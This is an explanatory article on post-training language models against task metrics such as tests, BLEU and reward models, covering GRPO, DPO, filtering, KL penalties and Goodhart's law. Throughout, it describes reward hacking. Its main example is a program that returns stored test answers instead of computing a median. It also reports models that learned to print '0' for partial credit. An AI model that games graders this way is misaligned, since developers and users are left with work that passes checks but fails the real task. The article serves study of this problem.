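# Training language models directly on task metrics: gains, metric gaming and Goodhart's law

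## What it means to train a model on a task metric

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, or token, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it further, in stages called post-training, to answer questions, write code or translate. One way to do post-training is to use a task metric, which is a fixed rule or program that computes a numerical score for an output. The score might be the share of tests that a piece of code passes, or the number of words that a translation has in common with a professional's. Developers score the model's outputs with the metric and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

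The idea of training a model on a task metric is older than chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how systems that generate text used to learn by imitation. At each step, the model was given the correct preceding words and had to predict the next one. Researchers then judged the finished system by a different measure, usually its overlap with a human-written reference. Training directly on that measure seemed the obvious solution, and from about 2016 researchers tried it on translation, captioning and summarisation. Training on task metrics now has a much larger role. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists training on automatically checked answers as one of the three main methods of post-training, alongside imitating good examples and learning from preferences.

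The difficulty is that a metric measures only part of what people want from an output, while training pushes on the metric alone.

### A function and three tests

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes the function, and another program runs it on [3, 1, 2] (median 2), [7] (median 7) and [1, 2, 3, 4] (median 2.5). The model receives a reward of 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise.

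The rule "all three tests pass" is the task metric, and the program that applies it is the grader (called a verifier in much of the literature). The goal is what the test writers wanted, a function that returns the median of any list a user might give it. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Lambert defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible outputs, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. Given the same prompt a hundred times, the model will write many different programs, and training changes how often it writes each one.

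Take four of those programs:

- A correct one sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values. It earns 1.
- A careless one always returns a single middle value. It fails on the four-element list and earns 0.
- A duplicate-dropping one throws away repeated numbers before sorting. For [1, 1, 1, 5] it returns 3 instead of 1, but none of the test lists has a repeated number, so it earns 1.
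- A stored-answer one computes nothing. It compares the input with the three test lists, which the model may have found in the prompt or in a nearby file, and returns the expected result. It also earns 1.

The duplicate-dropping and stored-answer programs are false positives, wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the situation in symbols. Let $r^\star(x,y)$ be the true objective, which nobody can compute, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy, meaning whatever score the training optimises in its place. Their "proxy gap" is

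$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

If a correct median function is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is 0 for the correct program and −1 for each false positive. Calculating the gap by subtraction requires the goal and proxy to share a scale, which they seldom do outside toy cases. The same survey also gives a more practical definition, under which a proxy is misspecified if it doesn't preserve the goal's ranking of outputs. The three tests are misspecified by this definition because they give the stored-answer program the same score as the correct one.

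Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. This copy is the reference model, and it gives them something to measure drift against. The standard measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the policy favours outputs that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model writes one particular program once in a thousand attempts, and the trained policy writes it every time, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9. A large value means that the model has moved, for better or worse. To learn which, somebody needs a held-out score, a measure of the goal that played no part in training. For the median function that could be a comparison with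 a trusted library on a thousand random lists.

### Where the score comes from

The oldest task metrics used as rewards measure word overlap with a reference text. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, measures roughly what share of an output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 and used mostly for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Both take little compute, but they compare only wording. Against the reference "the committee rejected the plan", the sentence "the committee approved the plan" matches four words out of five despite meaning the opposite, while "the panel turned the proposal down" means much the same but matches only the two uses of "the". Gehrmann also records that models trained with these metrics as rewards learned to produce disfluent text that maximised the score.

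A program can also check the output directly, by comparing a final answer with a stored one or by running code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Although the checks involve no opinion, Wang and colleagues argue that they are less robust than people often assume, because they cover only the outcome and not how the model reached it. A correct guess with invented working gets the same reward as a real derivation. Code tests likewise miss whatever they don't cover, which may include security, readability or how the code handles a list with repeated numbers.

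Learned quality metrics, such as BLEURT and CometKiwi, are neural networks trained to predict human judgments of a text. CometKiwi scores a translation without a reference. Learned metrics can give credit to a paraphrase, and according to Gehrmann, the move from matching words to matching meaning significantly reduced reward hacking. But they can also rely on features that merely correlated with good ratings in their training data. Their scores are often badly calibrated too, so a five-point difference may not represent the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

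Where a task has no single right answer, a developer can have another language model grade the output against a rubric, a list of criteria for that one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The rest are principles, such as precision and engaging language. The rubric covers far more of the goal than a string match could, but no criterion directly requires that the artefacts exist. The closest is a general requirement to communicate accurately, and which errors that catches depends on the grading model's knowledge. Gehrmann also cites two studies in which the level of detail in a grading model's instructions had little effect on its performance, which suggests that such models rely on their own criteria.

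The remaining source is a reward model, a network that developers fit to human comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. A score difference of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output. Only differences enter the formula, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward model can in principle register anything that people notice, including tone, tact and a sensible refusal. It also picks up what merely impresses them: Gehrmann's survey collects findings of a bias towards confident-sounding answers, towards long ones,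 and towards style over content.

### How a metric gets into preference training

Reward models are used in preference fine-tuning, where the training data are pairs of outputs with the better one labelled. Unlike imitation, which only gives the model a text to copy, each pair also includes an output to avoid, and the label compares whole responses rather than individual tokens. A developer can fit a reward model to the pairs and train the policy against it, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

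The label in a preference pair doesn't have to come from a person. If a model writes two median functions and only one passes the tests, that one can be labelled as better, and the rest of training proceeds as it would with a human label. Lambert addresses this case because it had caused confusion in the literature, and concludes that a reward model fitted to correct-versus-incorrect pairs is still a Bradley–Terry model. A BLEU or CometKiwi score can also rank a pair, so the phrase "trained on preferences" doesn't specify whose preferences were used, or whether they came from people. Gehrmann observes that researchers commonly use metrics to produce training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metrics they use.

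Ranking also discards how much better one output is than another. A translation that is slightly better than its rival yields the same kind of pair as one that is much better, unless the developer adds a margin to the training loss, as Meta did for the reward models behind Llama 2.

### Are reward models and metrics the same thing?

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are very nearly the same thing. Each takes a generated text and returns a number for how good it is. The people who build them need the same sort of human judgments and run into the same spurious correlations. Both are used to improve models, but a reward does so directly, while people use an evaluation metric to find what needs fixing. For Gehrmann, the key difference is that metrics tend to be specialised, whereas reward models tend to judge broad abilities across many tasks.

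Although reward models and evaluation metrics are so alike, researchers in the two fields seem to cite each other little. Gehrmann examined up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in the title and abstract. Under 10 per cent of citations were to the other field, whereas almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards. Sorting by keyword is imprecise, but the difference is large.

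Two small experiments are meant to show the drawbacks of the separation. In the first, the task was to pick which of two translations human raters had scored higher, using the hard half of a reward-model benchmark, where random guessing scores 50 per cent. CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, scored 86 per cent for English into Chinese, against 80 for GPT-4o, and 68 for English into German, one point behind the best large model. For translation into English, it scored only 59 per cent from either language, against 71 and 77 for GPT-4o. The second experiment tested how well metrics and prompted language models judge whether a summary's claims are attributable to the source article. A dedicated metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, against 0.50 for the best prompted model, though the metric had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

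Both experiments compare metrics with general-purpose language models acting as judges, and neither includes a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They are decent evidence that reward researchers overlook useful metrics, but weaker evidence about whether metrics beat reward models in general.

However, Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. A narrow metric should have a clear definition that works across organisations. A chatbot's reward model also reflects its maker's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so two companies' reward models are hard to compare. Gehrmann also cites Goodhart's law to argue that if the same score is used both to train a model and to evaluate it, nobody has an independent measure of the result.

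### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, stated his law in 1975 in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* gives the paper's title as "Problems of Monetary Management". Central banks had begun to guide policy with targets for the money supply, relying on relationships that had held in past data. Goodhart recalled, in a passage that the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) appears to reprint, that these relationships broke down most severely for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. This led to his remark, meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

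The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability. This wording brings to mind people who game a target, such as a school that teaches to the exam. Goodhart's original wording applies even when nobody games the target. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University illustrates it with a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings in the hope of slowing population growth. Couples marry without rings, and have children whether or not they marry. Ring sales were correlated with births but didn't cause them, and the correlation broke down once the government relied on it. Training on a metric can go wrong in either way, through gaming or through a correlation that breaks down.

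### Telling the failures apart

People easily confuse over-optimisation with overfitting, a familiar failure in machine learning. Lambert distinguishes them by what the two diverging scores measure. In overfitting, both scores use the same measure, but the model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. For example, it passes the tests for programming problems it has practised on and fails the tests for new problems. An over-optimised model keeps passing tests, even on new problems, while its programs get worse by the standard of the goal. New problems with the same kind of test are therefore enough to expose overfitting, but detecting over-optimisation requires a different measure.

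Over-optimisation and overfitting are harder to separate when the proxy is itself a learned model. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The policy had learned to exploit quirks of one reward model, so overfitting in the reward model had led to over-optimisation of the policy. The experiment would not have detected a flaw common to both halves, such as a preference for long answers among all the raters, because exploiting it would have raised both scores.

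Metric gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal. It differs from an honest mistake, but a single reward cannot show the difference. The duplicate-dropping program is a real attempt to compute the median that has a bug and passes the tests by luck. The stored-answer program does not compute a median at all, yet it also earns 1. The difference appears over many problems. On hard problems, real attempts may pass the tests four times in ten, and those with bugs usually fail. Copying the expected answers passes every time, so training will make copying more common and real attempts rarer. This fits the definition in Wang and colleagues, who describe reward hacking as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. The definition does not require intent,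 and a policy can drift into storing answers without anything that could be called a plan.

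## How a score changes the model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and developers train it by following a gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the amount by which some quantity would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. In imitation training, that quantity is the probability of the correct next token, which changes smoothly with the weights, whereas a test result changes in jumps. Suppose a model always picks its most probable token and writes the median function that fails on the four-element list. If one weight increases by a millionth, the token probabilities shift very slightly, but the model writes the same program, which still fails. Only a change big enough to swap one token for another can move the score from 0 to 1. Between jumps the score is flat, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to determine how to change the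 weights.

The way round this is to stop asking about the score of one output and ask about the average score over everything the model might write. If the model passes the tests in 25 per cent of its attempts, a tiny change to the weights can raise that to 25.001 per cent. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ depend on the weights. The reward $r$ for a given program is a constant, however the grader arrived at it. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

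$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

There are too many possible programs to sum over, so the training code estimates the sum from a few samples. The model writes several programs and the grader scores them. For each program, the training code computes the change to the weights that would make that program more likely, multiplies it by the score, and then averages the results. The procedure uses only a single number from the grader for each program, so the grader can be a test suite, a BLEU script or another language model. Error messages and the names of failed tests are lost unless somebody builds them into the score.

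### The objective

Developers often subtract a charge for drifting away from the reference model, so that the quantity they maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a certain program once in a thousand attempts, and a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 6.9. If no other program passes, switching to that policy raises the average reward by almost 1. The switch is worthwhile at $\beta = 0.1$, where the penalty is 0.69, but not at $\beta = 0.2$, where the penalty of 1.38 is larger than the gain.

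This objective has an exact solution, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for pass-or-fail rewards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with each output reweighted by its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, every passing output gains by the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to every failing one. For a reference model that passes a quarter of the time, $\beta = 0.5$ gives a factor of 7.4 and an optimal pass rate of 71 per cent, and $\beta = 0.1$ gives a factor of about 22,000 and a pass rate of 99.99 per cent.

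The optimal policy scales the probabilities of any two passing outputs by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes a correct median function twice as often as the stored-answer program, the optimal policy does too, at any value of $\beta$. The penalty does not depend on which of the two is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes it as limiting how far the policy moves but not the direction.

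Training methods differ in how they move the weights towards this theoretical optimum, or something like it, and in how much of the grader's information they discard.

### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers had been tuning older statistical systems directly on evaluation metrics since the early 2000s. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought the technique to neural networks. It works on a list of candidate translations $S(x)$ for each source sentence. A loss $\Delta(y)$, such as the negative of the BLEU score, says how bad each candidate is, and training lowers the average loss over the list, called the risk:

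$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y)\,\Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

$Q$ is the model's probability for a candidate, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates in the list add up to one. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favours candidates that already have a high probability under the model.

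Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, so that the first is the best. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. The direction of the shift comes from differentiating the formula, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y)\,\big(\Delta(y) - R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

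Training changes each candidate's log-probability according to how its loss compares with the list's average. At the starting point, the best candidate is 0.5 better than average and the worst is 0.2 worse, so training raises the log-probability of the best and lowers that of the worst. The remaining candidate's loss of −0.5 equals the average, so its log-probability isn't pushed either way. In a list of worse translations, the same candidate would be better than average, and training would push its log-probability up.

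Researchers choose how to build the list of candidates. Shen and colleagues drew up to 100 samples per sentence, removed duplicates and added the human reference translation, so training could raise the probability of an output the model would never have written by itself. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used a list that took less compute to produce. It had 12 candidates from beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial translations at each step. They trained on these lists only after the model had learned most of its translation ability through ordinary imitation training.

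Minimum risk training keeps the size of the score differences, so a translation that beats the average by 20 points gets ten times the weight of one that beats it by two. It discards translations that aren't on the list and, because $Q$ rescales the probabilities, it also discards the list's total probability. Twelve candidates that together account for 60 per cent of what the model would write can produce the same $Q$ and the same risk as twelve that account for 1 per cent.

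### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The sampled gradient from the start of this section is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Used as it stands, it is very noisy. If the reward is a BLEU score, which is never negative, then every sample gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only the strength of the push tells them apart. REINFORCE therefore subtracts a baseline $b$, a guess at the reward one should have expected:

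$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage. Training makes samples that score better than expected more likely and those that score worse less likely. Lambert explains that subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sample itself.

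The later algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice for training on human preferences, learns it with a second network about as large as the policy, which predicts the eventual reward at every token. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without that network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also samples a group of $G$ outputs per prompt but uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

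$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero. The policy then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping, which GRPO takes over from PPO, matters when developers take several steps on one batch of samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good sample stops getting pushed once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The usual code applies this token by token. That limit is relative to the previous round of training, so over hundreds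 of rounds the policy can still travel a long way. Only the KL term refers to the starting model.

Suppose the model writes eight median functions and two pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each passing program has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failing program has an advantage of $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$.

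If one of the two passing programs sorts the list properly and the other is the stored-answer program, both get +1.73, and training raises the probability of their tokens with equal weight. Similarly, a program that passes two of three tests and one that doesn't parse both get −0.58. Every token in a program also gets the same advantage, so when a sensible first half is followed by one wrong line, training lowers the probability of both.

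The advantages depend on how many of the group pass:

| Passing, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A pass earns the largest push when it is the only one in its group. On a hard problem, that pass may be a real solution, or it may be the one attempt in eight that found the expected answers in a file, in which case the exploit gets +2.65. The last column shows Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division because dividing inflates the weight of prompts on which nearly all samples pass or nearly all fail. Lambert sees a drawback in omitting it, since the model can often learn the most from prompts with one success in many attempts.

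When every sample in a group passes or every sample fails, the scores are all the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no pass. Generating those samples still takes compute. One way to cope is to store the samples with non-zero advantage in a buffer and update the model only when there are enough to fill a batch, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) did for its GRPO runs.

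### Training on accepted samples

A simpler method needs no advantages. The developer samples many outputs from the model, lets the grader discard the ones that fail, and then runs ordinary imitation training on the rest, as if a person had written them. Lambert's name for this is rejection sampling. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad r \in \{0,1\},$$

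which is just the log-probability of the accepted outputs. What this training aims at is the distribution that Dymetman calls the filtered model:

$$p_*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/A & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman proves that, of all the policies that always pass, the filtered model is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. It is also the limit of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Filtering and the KL-regularised objective with a very small $\beta$ therefore have the same destination in theory, although they get there by different means.

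Suppose the reference model writes correct median functions in 10 per cent of its attempts, functions that drop duplicates in 10 per cent and functions that return stored answers in 5 per cent, and visibly fails in the other 75 per cent. The filter removes only the visible failures, so 40 per cent of the accepted set is correct, 40 per cent drops duplicates and 20 per cent returns stored answers. Most of the resulting training set is therefore wrong.

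Filtering discards failed outputs, so training on the accepted samples makes a particular mistake less likely only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. GRPO uses the failures to lower the probability of particular mistakes directly. If the score is continuous, filtering by a threshold also erases the difference between an output that barely passes and an excellent one. Problems the model never solves contribute no examples, while easy problems contribute many unless there is a cap on examples per problem.

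### DPO on pairs ranked by the metric

Direct preference optimisation starts from the exact solution $\pi^*$ and turns it around. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So any policy implies a reward function, namely the one for which it would be optimal. The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting it in gives the loss for a pair in which $y_w$ is the better output and $y_l$ the worse, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write it:

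$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

With a task metric, the higher-scoring output of each pair serves as $y_w$. The loss is a differentiable function of the weights.

The scores themselves do not appear in it, so a pair that scores 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much as one that scores 0.90 and 0.40. A difference of 0.01 on a learned metric may well be noise, so a developer who uses every pair will train on many whose order is essentially random, and may prefer to keep only pairs with a wide gap. With pass-or-fail scores, every pair consists of one pass and one fail. The group of eight above yields twelve such pairs, and the stored-answer program is the winner in six of them.

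The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on how probable either output is by itself. Rafailov and colleagues note that the probability of the preferred output often falls during training, while that of the rejected output falls faster. The loss does not control which other outputs gain the lost probability. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the grader never scores what the policy has started to write since the pairs were made.

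People disagree about close pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this. A fixed metric, however, ranks the same pair the same way every time. The formula gives a probability of 100 per cent only when the gap is infinite, so the loss keeps falling, though ever more slowly, as the policy widens the gap. Rafailov and colleagues describe a variant called IPO that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, $(z - 1)^2$, where $z$ is the expression inside the brackets. This loss pulls the gap towards a set size and penalises overshooting.

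### Best-of-n

A developer can also get higher scores without changing the weights. In best-of-n, the model writes $n$ outputs and the user sees only the one the grader scores highest. A model that passes a quarter of the time has a 90 per cent chance of at least one pass in eight attempts. The improvement lasts only as long as the model generates eight samples per question, and the grader has to be available when the question comes in. That is realistic for a coding problem with tests, but not for a translation metric that needs a human reference, because anyone who has the reference doesn't need the model's translation.

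Selection changes what the user receives, so it has a KL divergence too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.2 for eight samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Every output comes from the unchanged model, so best-of-n can't return anything that the model would not have written anyway. Wahi points out that this offers less protection than it may seem to, because more draws reach rarer outputs. An exploit that the model writes once in a thousand attempts turns up in fewer than 1 per cent of batches of eight, but in 63 per cent of batches of a thousand. If it gets a higher score than the honest attempts, the grader will pick it each time it turns up. With a pass-or-fail score it only ties with the other passes, and chance decides.

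### What recent recipes do with the KL term

Shao and colleagues included the KL penalty when they introduced GRPO. *Sparsity Curse*, from June 2026, still describes such a penalty as "commonly added" in training on verifiable rewards, though this is a summary of the field and not a count of recipes. Lambert reports that the penalty has become rarer since developers moved from human preferences to checkable answers, and that many codebases for reasoning models switch it off. Dymetman traces the argument for dropping it to papers from 2025 that found it too conservative for models that write long chains of reasoning. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because developers no longer need to keep a copy of the reference model loaded.

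Individual papers from 2026 go both ways. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools, omits the term. So do the code-generation experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which trains models to unlearn material, keeps it, which makes sense for a task where everything else in the model is supposed to stay as it was. Its recipe estimates the divergence token by token from the samples, using

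$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the penalty is 0.19. These research recipes are weak evidence about what the largest developers do.

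Dymetman states precisely the problem with dropping the term. With $\beta = 0$ and a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that writes one passing program over and over gets the same score as one that keeps the full variety of passing programs. Which policy training produces then depends on accidents of the optimiser.

A small $\beta$ helps less than the theory of the filtered model suggests, because a real network can only approximate the ideal policy. Dymetman compares two approximations in a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. The first policy keeps nearly the original balance among the passing outputs and passes 93 per cent of the time. The second puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and passes 98 per cent of the time. In this example, the second policy scores better on the objective once $\beta$ drops below about 0.06.

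### Partial credit

Partial credit is usually meant to deal with groups in which every sample fails. The obvious scheme is to reward the share of tests passed, so the careless median function earns 0.67 instead of 0. Li and colleagues list three recipes from 2025 that do this, including the one for Xiaomi's MiMo model. Other methods adjust the formula. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that passes five of ten tests before failing one earns 0.25, and one that passes nine earns 0.81. *Beyond Binary* (2026) uses a weighted sum over tests. The plain pass rate is the special case in which all weights are equal, and the paper considers it misleading. If eight of ten tests are easy, a program can earn 0.8 without addressing the hard part of the problem.

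Li and colleagues tested whether using the pass rate as the reward helps. They trained three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, with 16 samples per problem and 768 training steps, and changed only the reward. The pass rate gave a denser signal: among groups of samples whose rewards varied, 77.5 per cent had three or more distinct rewards. In the main experiment the model also learned faster at first, but the advantage had gone by the end. In three of the four comparisons, the chance of solving a test problem in one attempt differed by 0.3 points or less, and in the fourth the pass-rate model was 2.2 points behind. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was about two points lower with the pass rate in all four. That is about eight of the 403 test problems, so the experiment is better evidence that partial credit doesn't help than that it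 does harm. Weighting the tests by difficulty, or switching to pass-or-fail after a third of the training, made no clear difference.

They attribute this to the pass rate being a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass most of the tests without being a step toward a correct program, while a nearly correct program may fail most of them because of one mistake. When no sample in a group passes every test, the updates from the partly successful samples push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out.

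Some schemes give credit before any test passes. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) brings the score to 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, and keeps the last 0.4 for the tests. A program that only prints "0" would earn 0.6. *Agnostics* (2025) tested a smaller bonus of 0.2 for code that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. The models began writing what they called drafts, programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Their reward from the bonus rose faster than their reward from solving problems, and they ended up with lower full-credit scores than the comparison model.

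A bonus of 0.2 can have as much effect as a full reward of 1 under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven samples on a hard problem crash and one prints "0", the rewards are seven 0s and one 0.2. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.066, so the program that prints "0" has an advantage of +2.65. A fully correct program would get the same advantage if the other seven scored 0. Li and colleagues suspect that this rescaling is why partial credit sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

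## What training on checkable answers and tests gains

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a recipe for it. Its developers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, kept the objective already used for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output. In mathematics, the function compared the final answer with a stored one. In precise instruction following, it tested a constraint that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. The reward was all or nothing, and the training algorithm was PPO. The paper made modest claims of targeted improvements on benchmarks like GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with no loss on other tasks.

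The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, credit it with popularising checkable rewards in combination with GRPO. They add that such rewards now underpin most open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text, without an imitation stage in between. Researchers call this zero RL, and they like it for experiments because no other post-training can account for the change in the model.

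The gains can be large. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, for 300 steps and raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and single-attempt accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 short programming tasks, and it improved on tasks outside the training set.

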